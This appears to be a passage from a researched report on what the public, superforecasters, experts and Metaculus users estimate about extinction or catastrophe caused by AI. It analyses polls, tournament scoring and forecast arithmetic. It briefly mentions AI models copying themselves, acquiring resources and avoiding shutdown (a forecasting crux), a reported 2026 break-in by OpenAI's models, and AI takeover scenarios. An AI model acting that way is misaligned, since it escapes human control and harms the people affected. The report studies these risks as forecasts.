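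In YouGov's 2023 poll, 17% of Britons picked AI from a list. Rethink Priorities found a lower figure without a list, even though nearly all its respondents named three causes and YouGov's picked about two on average. Naming more causes should have raised the figure for every threat, and it probably did for climate change, which 38% picked in YouGov's poll. To explain the lower figure for AI, Rethink Priorities suggested that people may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

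Elsey and Moss had looked for signs of such embarrassment in 2023 by asking respondents what other people believed. On average, respondents guessed that 18% of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, but only 9% gave that answer themselves. Some may have been hiding their own view, but people are also bad at guessing how common an opinion is, so the test is inconclusive.

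The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has asked Americans nearly the same question four times. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers among their three answers. Otto reports that 7% did so in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the most recent round.

With 300 respondents per round, chance could easily explain the step from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 7% to 24%. The observatory recruits respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they may come across AI more than most Americans do. Otto calls the method rough and thinks the 24% means little by itself because some participants did not take the questions seriously. The trend is more believable than any single figure, provided the mix of people using Prolific has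 not changed much.

The observatory's figure rose between April 2023 and April 2024, while the share concerned in YouGov's polls fell. These results are compatible because awareness of the idea can spread without more people being persuaded by it. For example, someone who had never linked AI with extinction might still have said "somewhat concerned" when YouGov raised the idea in 2023, and a year later might have known the argument well enough to mention it unprompted. Someone else who had heard the argument might have dismissed it by then.

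### The public's view of the extinction statement

Days after the Center for AI Safety published its May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When asked about support rather than agreement, 58% were in favor and 22% were opposed. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, though a majority of every age group supported the statement.

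Support for the statement was much higher than one would expect, given that 4% had chosen AI as the most likely cause of extinction six weeks earlier. But respondents, like the signers, could agree with the statement while thinking nuclear war far more dangerous. They also didn't have to endorse any policy or expense, since the statement mentions none.

The same respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people answered zero. The public's median was three times the 5% that AI researchers gave later that year for the broader outcome of extinction or disempowerment within a century.

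The 15% figure shows that many Americans didn't dismiss the possibility, and perhaps little else. Elsey and Moss warned that people who answer in percentages may not grasp what the numbers imply, and that the answers probably depend heavily on the response format. When other researchers asked a public sample for odds in the form "one in X", the estimates were far lower. The figure is therefore not good evidence that the public is three times as pessimistic as the experts.

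### Age, sex, party and country

Polls differ on whether younger or older people worry more. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, worry rose with age, from 46% of people under 35 to 61% of those aged 55 and over. In YouGov's poll that April, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Elsey and Moss also found that older people were less likely to expect extinction from AI.

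Monmouth reached people by telephone, and the others used online panels that people choose to join. Retired people who join such a panel are probably more at ease with computers than others their age. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 36% of those who relied heavily on technology were worried, compared with 56% of those who did not rely on it at all. This may explain why older people appear calm in online polls. It doesn't explain why young people appear so alarmed in them, or why, in YouGov's poll, frequent users of AI tools were more concerned (63%) than people who never used them (37%). The differences by age could depend on the polling method, so neither pattern is settled.

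Men and women differ less on extinction than on what to do about AI. In 2015, 45% of women and 42% of men told Monmouth they were worried, a gap well within the margin of error, although more women were *very* worried (20% vs. 12%). In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 17% of women and 16% of men picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. But Elsey and Moss found that men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause.

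Education made a much larger difference in 2015, when 54% of people with a high school education or less were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. That pattern might have changed now that AI can do much of the work graduates do.

Differences between parties can result from how a question is asked. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, which let people pick up to three causes of extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other threats. Rethink Priorities suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform seemed the most likely to mention AI and were among the least likely to mention climate change.

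When pollsters ask about AI alone, Democrats now seem to be the more worried party. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In August 2023, Republicans were as likely as Democrats to think AI could threaten the human race. The parties have probably diverged since then, but the two polls asked different questions, so they don't show by how much.

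Comparisons between countries are scarce. From YouGov's list of causes, 17% of British respondents in 2023 and 16% of American respondents in 2025 chose AI, and 55% of each group chose nuclear war. Early surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory found that 11% of Dutch and 7% of American respondents named AI unprompted. These are all rich Western countries, and the results may not apply to China or India.

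### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The highest figure for existential concern comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38% of 1,202 adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

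This 73% is well above Quinnipiac's own 54% from May 2023 and Monmouth's 55%, but the questions differed. In 2023, Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, even if they expected some of both. Monmouth's question is closer to Quinnipiac's newer one, but it asked about being "worried", which is arguably stronger than "concerned", and the newer Quinnipiac question includes both "could" and "potentially". Concern probably did grow, given the size of the gap and the news that month, but these polls can't show by how much.

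In 2026, YouGov found 41% of respondents concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question did not specify AI, so the figure is not part of YouGov's series on AI, though it looks similar.

Quinnipiac did repeat one relevant question within the year. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The warnings of that summer and autumn apparently had little effect on that opinion.

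An online poll for *Politico* asked people to rate the level of risk from AI rather than how concerned they were. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of 2,064 adults thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. These three answers together accounted for 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction were sincere, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing.

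People who worry about human survival may fear human misuse of AI more than machines that act on their own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many people hold both fears, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Wording again made a large difference in polls on the pace of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the exact questions from five polls, three of which are below.

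| Pollster and date | Adults | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 | 55% want companies to slow down or stop | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 | 77% want companies to slow down or stop | – | – |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart and offered similar choices, yet their results differ by 22 points. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop or slow the development of "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while the CBS question gave no reason or end date. A temporary halt for safety checks is easier to accept than an indefinite one. In all three polls, no more than 8% wanted AI to develop faster. Differences in wording don't seem to affect that result, but it doesn't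 measure fear of existential risk, since people may want a slowdown for many other reasons, such as protecting jobs.

### A widespread concern with a low rank

In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity. AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some people evidently say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost any disaster a pollster mentions. Such answers inflate the figure for AI but can't account for all of it, because nearly twice as many people were concerned about AI as about aliens.

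AI also ranks low among political problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents considered AI less important than problems such as war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In a separate test with 1,063 people, messages about AI's threat to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

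Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation, and they argue that campaigners should talk about familiar harms instead of extinction. They think extinction messages do poorly partly because people avoid reminders of death. But people readily name nuclear war as a threat, even though it would also kill nearly everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that anti-nuclear campaigners could appeal to memories of the Second World War. That may explain the protests of the 1950s, but few of the Americans who ranked nuclear war first in 2025 can remember that war. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction from AI is unlikely or far off, as Elsey and Moss's respondents did.

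The public resembles AI researchers in this respect. In both groups, concern is common when somebody asks about extinction and rare when nobody does.

The polls can still matter politically when AI ranks low. In Britain, where only 17% picked AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2023, 64% wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from it, up from 44% a year earlier. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Governments can act on such opinions with little fear of a backlash, but they can also ignore them fairly safely as long as voters care more about other things, which is why Trippenbach and colleagues emphasize rank so heavily.

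Their fieldwork took place more than a year before the alarm of September 2026, and the rank may have risen since. Hendrix notes that during that autumn's midterm campaign Democrats attacked the Trump administration for resisting AI regulation, so some politicians evidently thought the issue could win votes.

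## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They spent up to four months on their estimates, whereas most people who answer polls and surveys about AI settle on one within minutes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, at what became the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted careful estimates of the risk from the main threats to humanity. They also wanted to know whether people who disagree about those threats can persuade one another. Participants mostly failed to persuade one another about AI.

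### Stages and payments

About half the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate answers to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost in a year. The rest were experts, including 32 on AI and smaller numbers on nuclear weapons, biology and climate. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, published a long interview with one of the organizers, the economist Ezra Karger, who described four stages:

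1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers combined the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

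Every participant had to estimate the chances of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answer a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They also had to explain their answers, and wrote more than five million words in all.

Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For the short-range questions, the organizers set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. In one such rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance then minimizes her expected penalty by answering 10%.

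No such rule works for extinction by 2100, because nobody could be rewarded for predicting it correctly. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 3% gets a penalty of 0.0009 and one who said 0.38% gets about 0.00001, so their scores would be almost the same even after 78 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, partly because good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

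The organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Participants first gave their own estimate of each long-range risk, with no money at stake. Then they predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates, which they couldn't see. In theory, the best way to predict them is to work out what a careful person would conclude, which is usually what the participant believes too.

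Reciprocal scoring depends heavily on whose answers people have to predict. Someone paid to guess what strangers think will report popular opinion, whether or not it is right. Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. A third of them answered without any reward, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the unpaid one. But superforecasters' good record is on short-range questions, and nobody knows whether they are good at forecasting extinction. Reciprocal scoring also penalizes a forecaster who takes account of something important that the others have missed.

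The tournament's best-known figures are medians of the unpaid answers, so they don't depend on whether reciprocal scoring works.

### The estimates for 2100

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |
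| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely of these causes of extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, and put its probability at 4%. Metaculus users put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 6% that summer, between the two groups' estimates.

The experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap concerns whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity in the first place. The experts thought such a catastrophe 5.6 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that a catastrophe would go on to become extinction about 25% of the time according to the experts and 18% according to the superforecasters, a much smaller difference. (Ratios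 of medians are only rough guides to what individuals think.)

The experts' 3% is not directly comparable with the 5% median in AI Impacts' survey, because the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment. Some participants argued that AI was unlikely to cause extinction because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to devote resources to killing them. Someone who accepted this argument could give extinction a very low probability and still expect AI to take over the world.

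Individual answers varied widely around the medians. One participant put extinction from AI at 22%, while 3 to 6% of the answers to each of four extinction questions were exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* shows that at least two-thirds of those zeros came from superforecasters. A forecast of zero is hard to defend because it implies that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, but these participants probably meant only that the chance was tiny. Some experts were also sceptical, and the institute later recruited two of them for a group of AI sceptics because their estimates were so low.

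Participants who best predicted others' answers, as measured by reciprocal score, tended to give low estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The best-scoring experts also gave much lower estimates than other experts. I think this is at most weak evidence about the risk itself. Better forecasters might see less danger, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so participants with low estimates would have guessed, correctly, that superforecasters' estimates were low.

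### What discussion changed

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Because both medians fell, the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts' initial estimate.

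Karger gives little weight to the change in the experts' forecasts. The change is statistically significant by a standard test, but that test assumes independent forecasts, and the experts had been talking to one another for months. News during the tournament may also have reassured some of them. In addition, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, which makes any change in the experts' views harder to interpret.

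Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened. In one type of argument, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of existential risks, and a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Such arguments did not change people's forecasts, but pointing out a fact they had overlooked did. Apparently, few such facts bear on whether AI will cause human extinction.

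The two groups agreed more about where to direct resources. The organizers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share.

### One chance in thirty million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. Karger first thought the organizers might as well have surveyed random people on the internet from the start.

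The researchers then asked the same people again, but first gave them ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from a lightning strike, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They also asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median answer for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

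The second answers are not reliable evidence of what people had believed all along. In a later experiment, the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list of examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant "extremely unlikely" and taken a figure from the scale they were shown. The new question also combined two changes, the examples and the "1 in X" format, so the results don't show which mattered more.

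Examples can improve an estimate as well as lower it. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then heard the figure for lightning and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. But Karger said that nobody yet knew whether examples help on average. Avital Morris, who also worked on the institute's research, points out that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. If so, any survey about extinction will tend to produce estimates that are too high.

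By September 2024 the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a weaker effect on them, because most of the experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a much weaker effect could still be large. If the new question reduced experts' answers by a factor a thousand times smaller than it did the public's, their 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

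One tournament result is evidence against so large an effect. The experts put the chance of extinction from natural causes at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, so they were evidently able to give very small percentages but chose not to for AI. However, scientists have published estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which gave forecasters a small number to start from, and no such figure exists for AI. The same doubt applies to the surveys of AI researchers. The experiment makes the exact level of these estimates much less trustworthy than comparisons made on the same scale, such as the finding that both groups in the tournament thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. It doesn't show that the researchers' median of 5% is too high by any particular factor, or that they are really unconcerned.

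### Why the groups disagreed

One explanation is that the experts were unusually worried to begin with. The organizers recruited them through existential risk organizations, university departments, companies, blogs and Twitter, and chose from about 500 applicants. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and does not claim that they represent their fields.

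Selection could also have narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong, so those who did join may have been more worried than most. Still, the two groups differed so much in their attendance at effective altruism meetings that selection probably accounts for a good part of the gap, though it can't explain why months of argument had so little effect.

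The superforecasters may have known too little about AI. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, later wrote an account of the tournament, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. McCluskey reported that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. One was mystified by how an AI could ever understand causality, until McCluskey pointed out existing work on the problem. McCluskey was no more impressed by the experts, and "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" among them. However, the organizers say that the experts included well-published AI researchers, and McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants.

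McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. The organizers' follow-up survey offers a check on this guess. When they asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the median for extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. This cut the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' from about eight to three, which closes roughly half the gap on a logarithmic scale but only a quarter of it in percentage points. The experts' estimate would probably have risen too under the same assumption, in which case the gap would have closed by less.

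The two groups disagreed much more about what powerful AI would do than about when it would arrive. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, a gap of 14 years in a forecast that ran to 2100. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3%. Some sceptics pointed out that earlier technologies, such as the internet, had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts had predicted.

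This supports the explanation that the groups started from different base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Alexander observes that they gave similar answers wherever there was plenty of past data, for example on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about events with no precedent, where a forecaster has to choose what counts as similar and skill with probabilities can't settle the choice. AI looks fairly safe compared with other overhyped technologies, and much less safe compared with the arrival of a more intelligent species.

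Several participants complained about low effort. One said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that they themselves had apparently been counted as a superforecaster without really being one. Another saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. McCluskey thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and that it stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. Others had a better experience, and one found the best discussions came late in the tournament.

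Carelessness would explain erratic answers better than it would explain a consistent gap between two groups. It might still explain why people didn't change their minds, since arguments they hadn't read couldn't persuade them. Karger agreed that some conversations were poor, comparing them to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand, but said any study is open to this complaint. The institute responded by running another study with fewer people, a single topic and much more time.

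### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes that study, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts who had given very low estimates in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of eleven experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

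At the start of the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

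Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock well. The study doesn't show how common such deadlock is, because the researchers picked people who disagreed strongly. Rosenberg and Karger later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions that events will settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. In their example, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.37% if the event happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, the two new estimates must average 1%, because anyone who expected the answer to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

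One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would be less worried if there was no such finding by then. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was the sort of real-world demonstration sceptics said they found more persuasive than theory, though it was not a finding that a model could do all three.

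Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the concerned group's median forecast for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would continue to require people. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions or high costs, compared with 4% from the concerned group. Still, the long delay the sceptics expect is the part of their position that most needs an argument, and a general belief that the world changes slowly is weak support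 for it when they also expect such capable machines within the century.

The groups' forecasts were closest for the next thousand years. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human wellbeing in that time. Karger concludes that both sides see AI as dangerous and differ mainly about when. That goes a little too far, because the thousand-year question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period. A sceptic might expect AI to make people miserable centuries from now and still think extinction very unlikely at any date. But many of the sceptics did not consider themselves unworried, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

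The definition of catastrophe may have widened the gap. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that killed no one would not count. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the focus on extinction was confusing and possibly misleading. Greenblatt thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

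### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than members of the public. Neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

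The experts did better on AI, however. The institute compared the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results of three tests of language models, and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
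| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters also forecast that the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, while the experts forecast $65 million. OpenAI finished GPT-4 before 2024, and it cost $63 million, according to a leak that Alexander cites.

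How much this favors the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate successes. They are far from independent, since a general jump in the ability of language models would raise all four. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent makes the outcomes about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results amount to a single event, the averages suggest a factor of about 2.5. The right factor is somewhere between the two, probably nearer 2.5.

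The experts' expectation of rapid change made their forecasts less accurate in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The climate and AI experts were mostly different people, but this is a reason not to conclude from the AI results that experts are better at forecasting technology in general.

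Accuracy on the short-range questions does not show who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by that accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the least accurate.

That result is weak evidence, partly because the settled questions covered topics from bioweapons to carbon capture, and skill on those may have little to do with judging AI. An accuracy score based only on AI questions would favor whoever had expected the fastest progress, even if they were no better at predicting which advances would happen and which would not, because nearly all the results so far have been on the side of faster progress.

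Karger also compared the third of participants who were most concerned about AI with the third who were least concerned, and found little difference between their median forecasts for the next few years. The outcomes will therefore do little to show which group was right. Better questions might separate the groups, but near-term progress in AI could not settle the disagreement on its own, because the sceptics put extinction at only 1% even assuming general AI by 2070. A superforecaster could admit to having badly underestimated the technology and still be far less worried than the experts.

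More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

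## Metaculus forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus began to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe in 2018, four years before the tournament. They can still revise their answers, so their forecasts, unlike the tournament's, span the release of ChatGPT. The record is patchy because the site displays a live figure and old values are often hard to find. It is also confusing, because Metaculus estimates of the chance that humanity is wiped out or nearly wiped out by 2100 have ranged from 0.3% to 12%, depending on the question and the method of averaging.

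### How the site works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organized its 2023 pause letter. Metaculus users move a slider to a probability instead of buying or selling anything, and they can change their answer until the question closes. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts and normally leaves out bots. If three people answer 80%, 60% and 20%, the community prediction is about 60%. The site hides this figure when a question opens, so that the first few answers don't sway the rest.

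Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction. To produce it, Metaculus weighted forecasters by their past accuracy and then "extremised" the result, moving it away from 50% to correct for common biases. On questions settled in 2021, the two figures were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.108 for the community prediction and 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. On global catastrophes, however, the two figures could differ by a factor of three.

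Metaculus scores everyone who answered a question once its outcome is known. Under the Baseline score, described in its *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and a perfect one earns 100. The FAQ's values for yes-or-no questions fit the formula 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A person who says 80% gets 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. Like the tournament's, this is a proper scoring rule. Forecasts must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%.

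### A score due in 2100

As in the tournament, such a rule fails when the event is human extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is 10%. If humanity survives, answering 10% earns her 85 points, while answering 0.1% would have earned 99.9. The 897-point penalty that should deter her from answering 0.1% applies only if humanity goes extinct, and she would not be alive to receive it. One user joked that the best strategy was therefore to enter the lowest probability allowed.

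The joke assumes that anyone will want points in 2100. Another forecaster put the chance that Metaculus still exists then at 6%, the chance that a given user is alive at 1%, and the chance that such a survivor would care about the score at 15%, which multiply to about one in 10,000. Fifteen points discounted that heavily give forecasters almost no reason to shade their answers downward. The more serious problem is that they also give forecasters almost no reason to research the questions or think hard about them. Metaculus pays cash prizes in its tournaments, but not for question series such as the one on global catastrophes, so careful answers to these questions depend on the forecasters' own conscientiousness.

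### The Ragnarök series

In October 2018 a user called Tamay began a set of questions named after the end of the world in Norse myth. Instead of asking directly whether AI will destroy humanity, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) divides the problem into stages. Three of the questions concern AI:

- **Population:** will the number of people fall by at least 10% in any period of five years before 2100? (Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018))
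- **Cause:** if that happens, will it result principally from the deployment of AI?
- **Severity:** if AI causes such a catastrophe, will it reduce the population by 95% or more? (This question opened in January 2019.)

Multiplying the first two answers together gives the chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying the result by the third gives the chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity. A 95% fall from today's population would still leave about 400 million people, roughly as many as were alive in the fifteenth century.

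Tamay (2021) published these products in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, using the forecasts weighted by track record, and later updated them. The right-hand column below is the near-extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure.

| Date | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction from AI by 2100 | Implied answer on severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 3.99% | 1.88% | 47% |
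| June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% |
| September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |

Tamay did not list the separate answers on population and cause for September 2023, but one can estimate them. The chances of catastrophe from the seven listed causes, which range from nuclear war to natural pandemics, add up to 12.7%. If the list is complete and the causes don't overlap, the chance of any catastrophe is 12.7% and AI's share of it is 6.16 ÷ 12.7, or 48.5%. The final estimate is then 12.7% × 48.5% × 55% = 3.39%.

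By this measure, AI was over twelve times as likely to bring humanity close to extinction as all the other causes combined. In June 2022 it had been five times as likely, according to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*. In Tamay's original 2021 table, nuclear war and biotechnology were each slightly more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but far less likely to end in near-extinction.

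Figures quoted from these tables can be out of date. Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts with its organizers, compared those forecasts with Metaculus figures of 3.99% and 1.9% that were already more than a year and a half old. Tamay's September 2023 update still gave the total chance of near-extinction from all causes as about 1.9%. That cannot be right, because AI alone accounts for 3.39%, and 1.9% matches the total for June 2022.

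### The same arithmetic with community predictions

The ordinary community predictions give higher results. In the table below, the answers in each row come from roughly the same period, but not always the same day. The last two columns are products of the first three.

| Period | Population | Cause | Severity | AI catastrophe | Near-extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | 24% | 22% | 51% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
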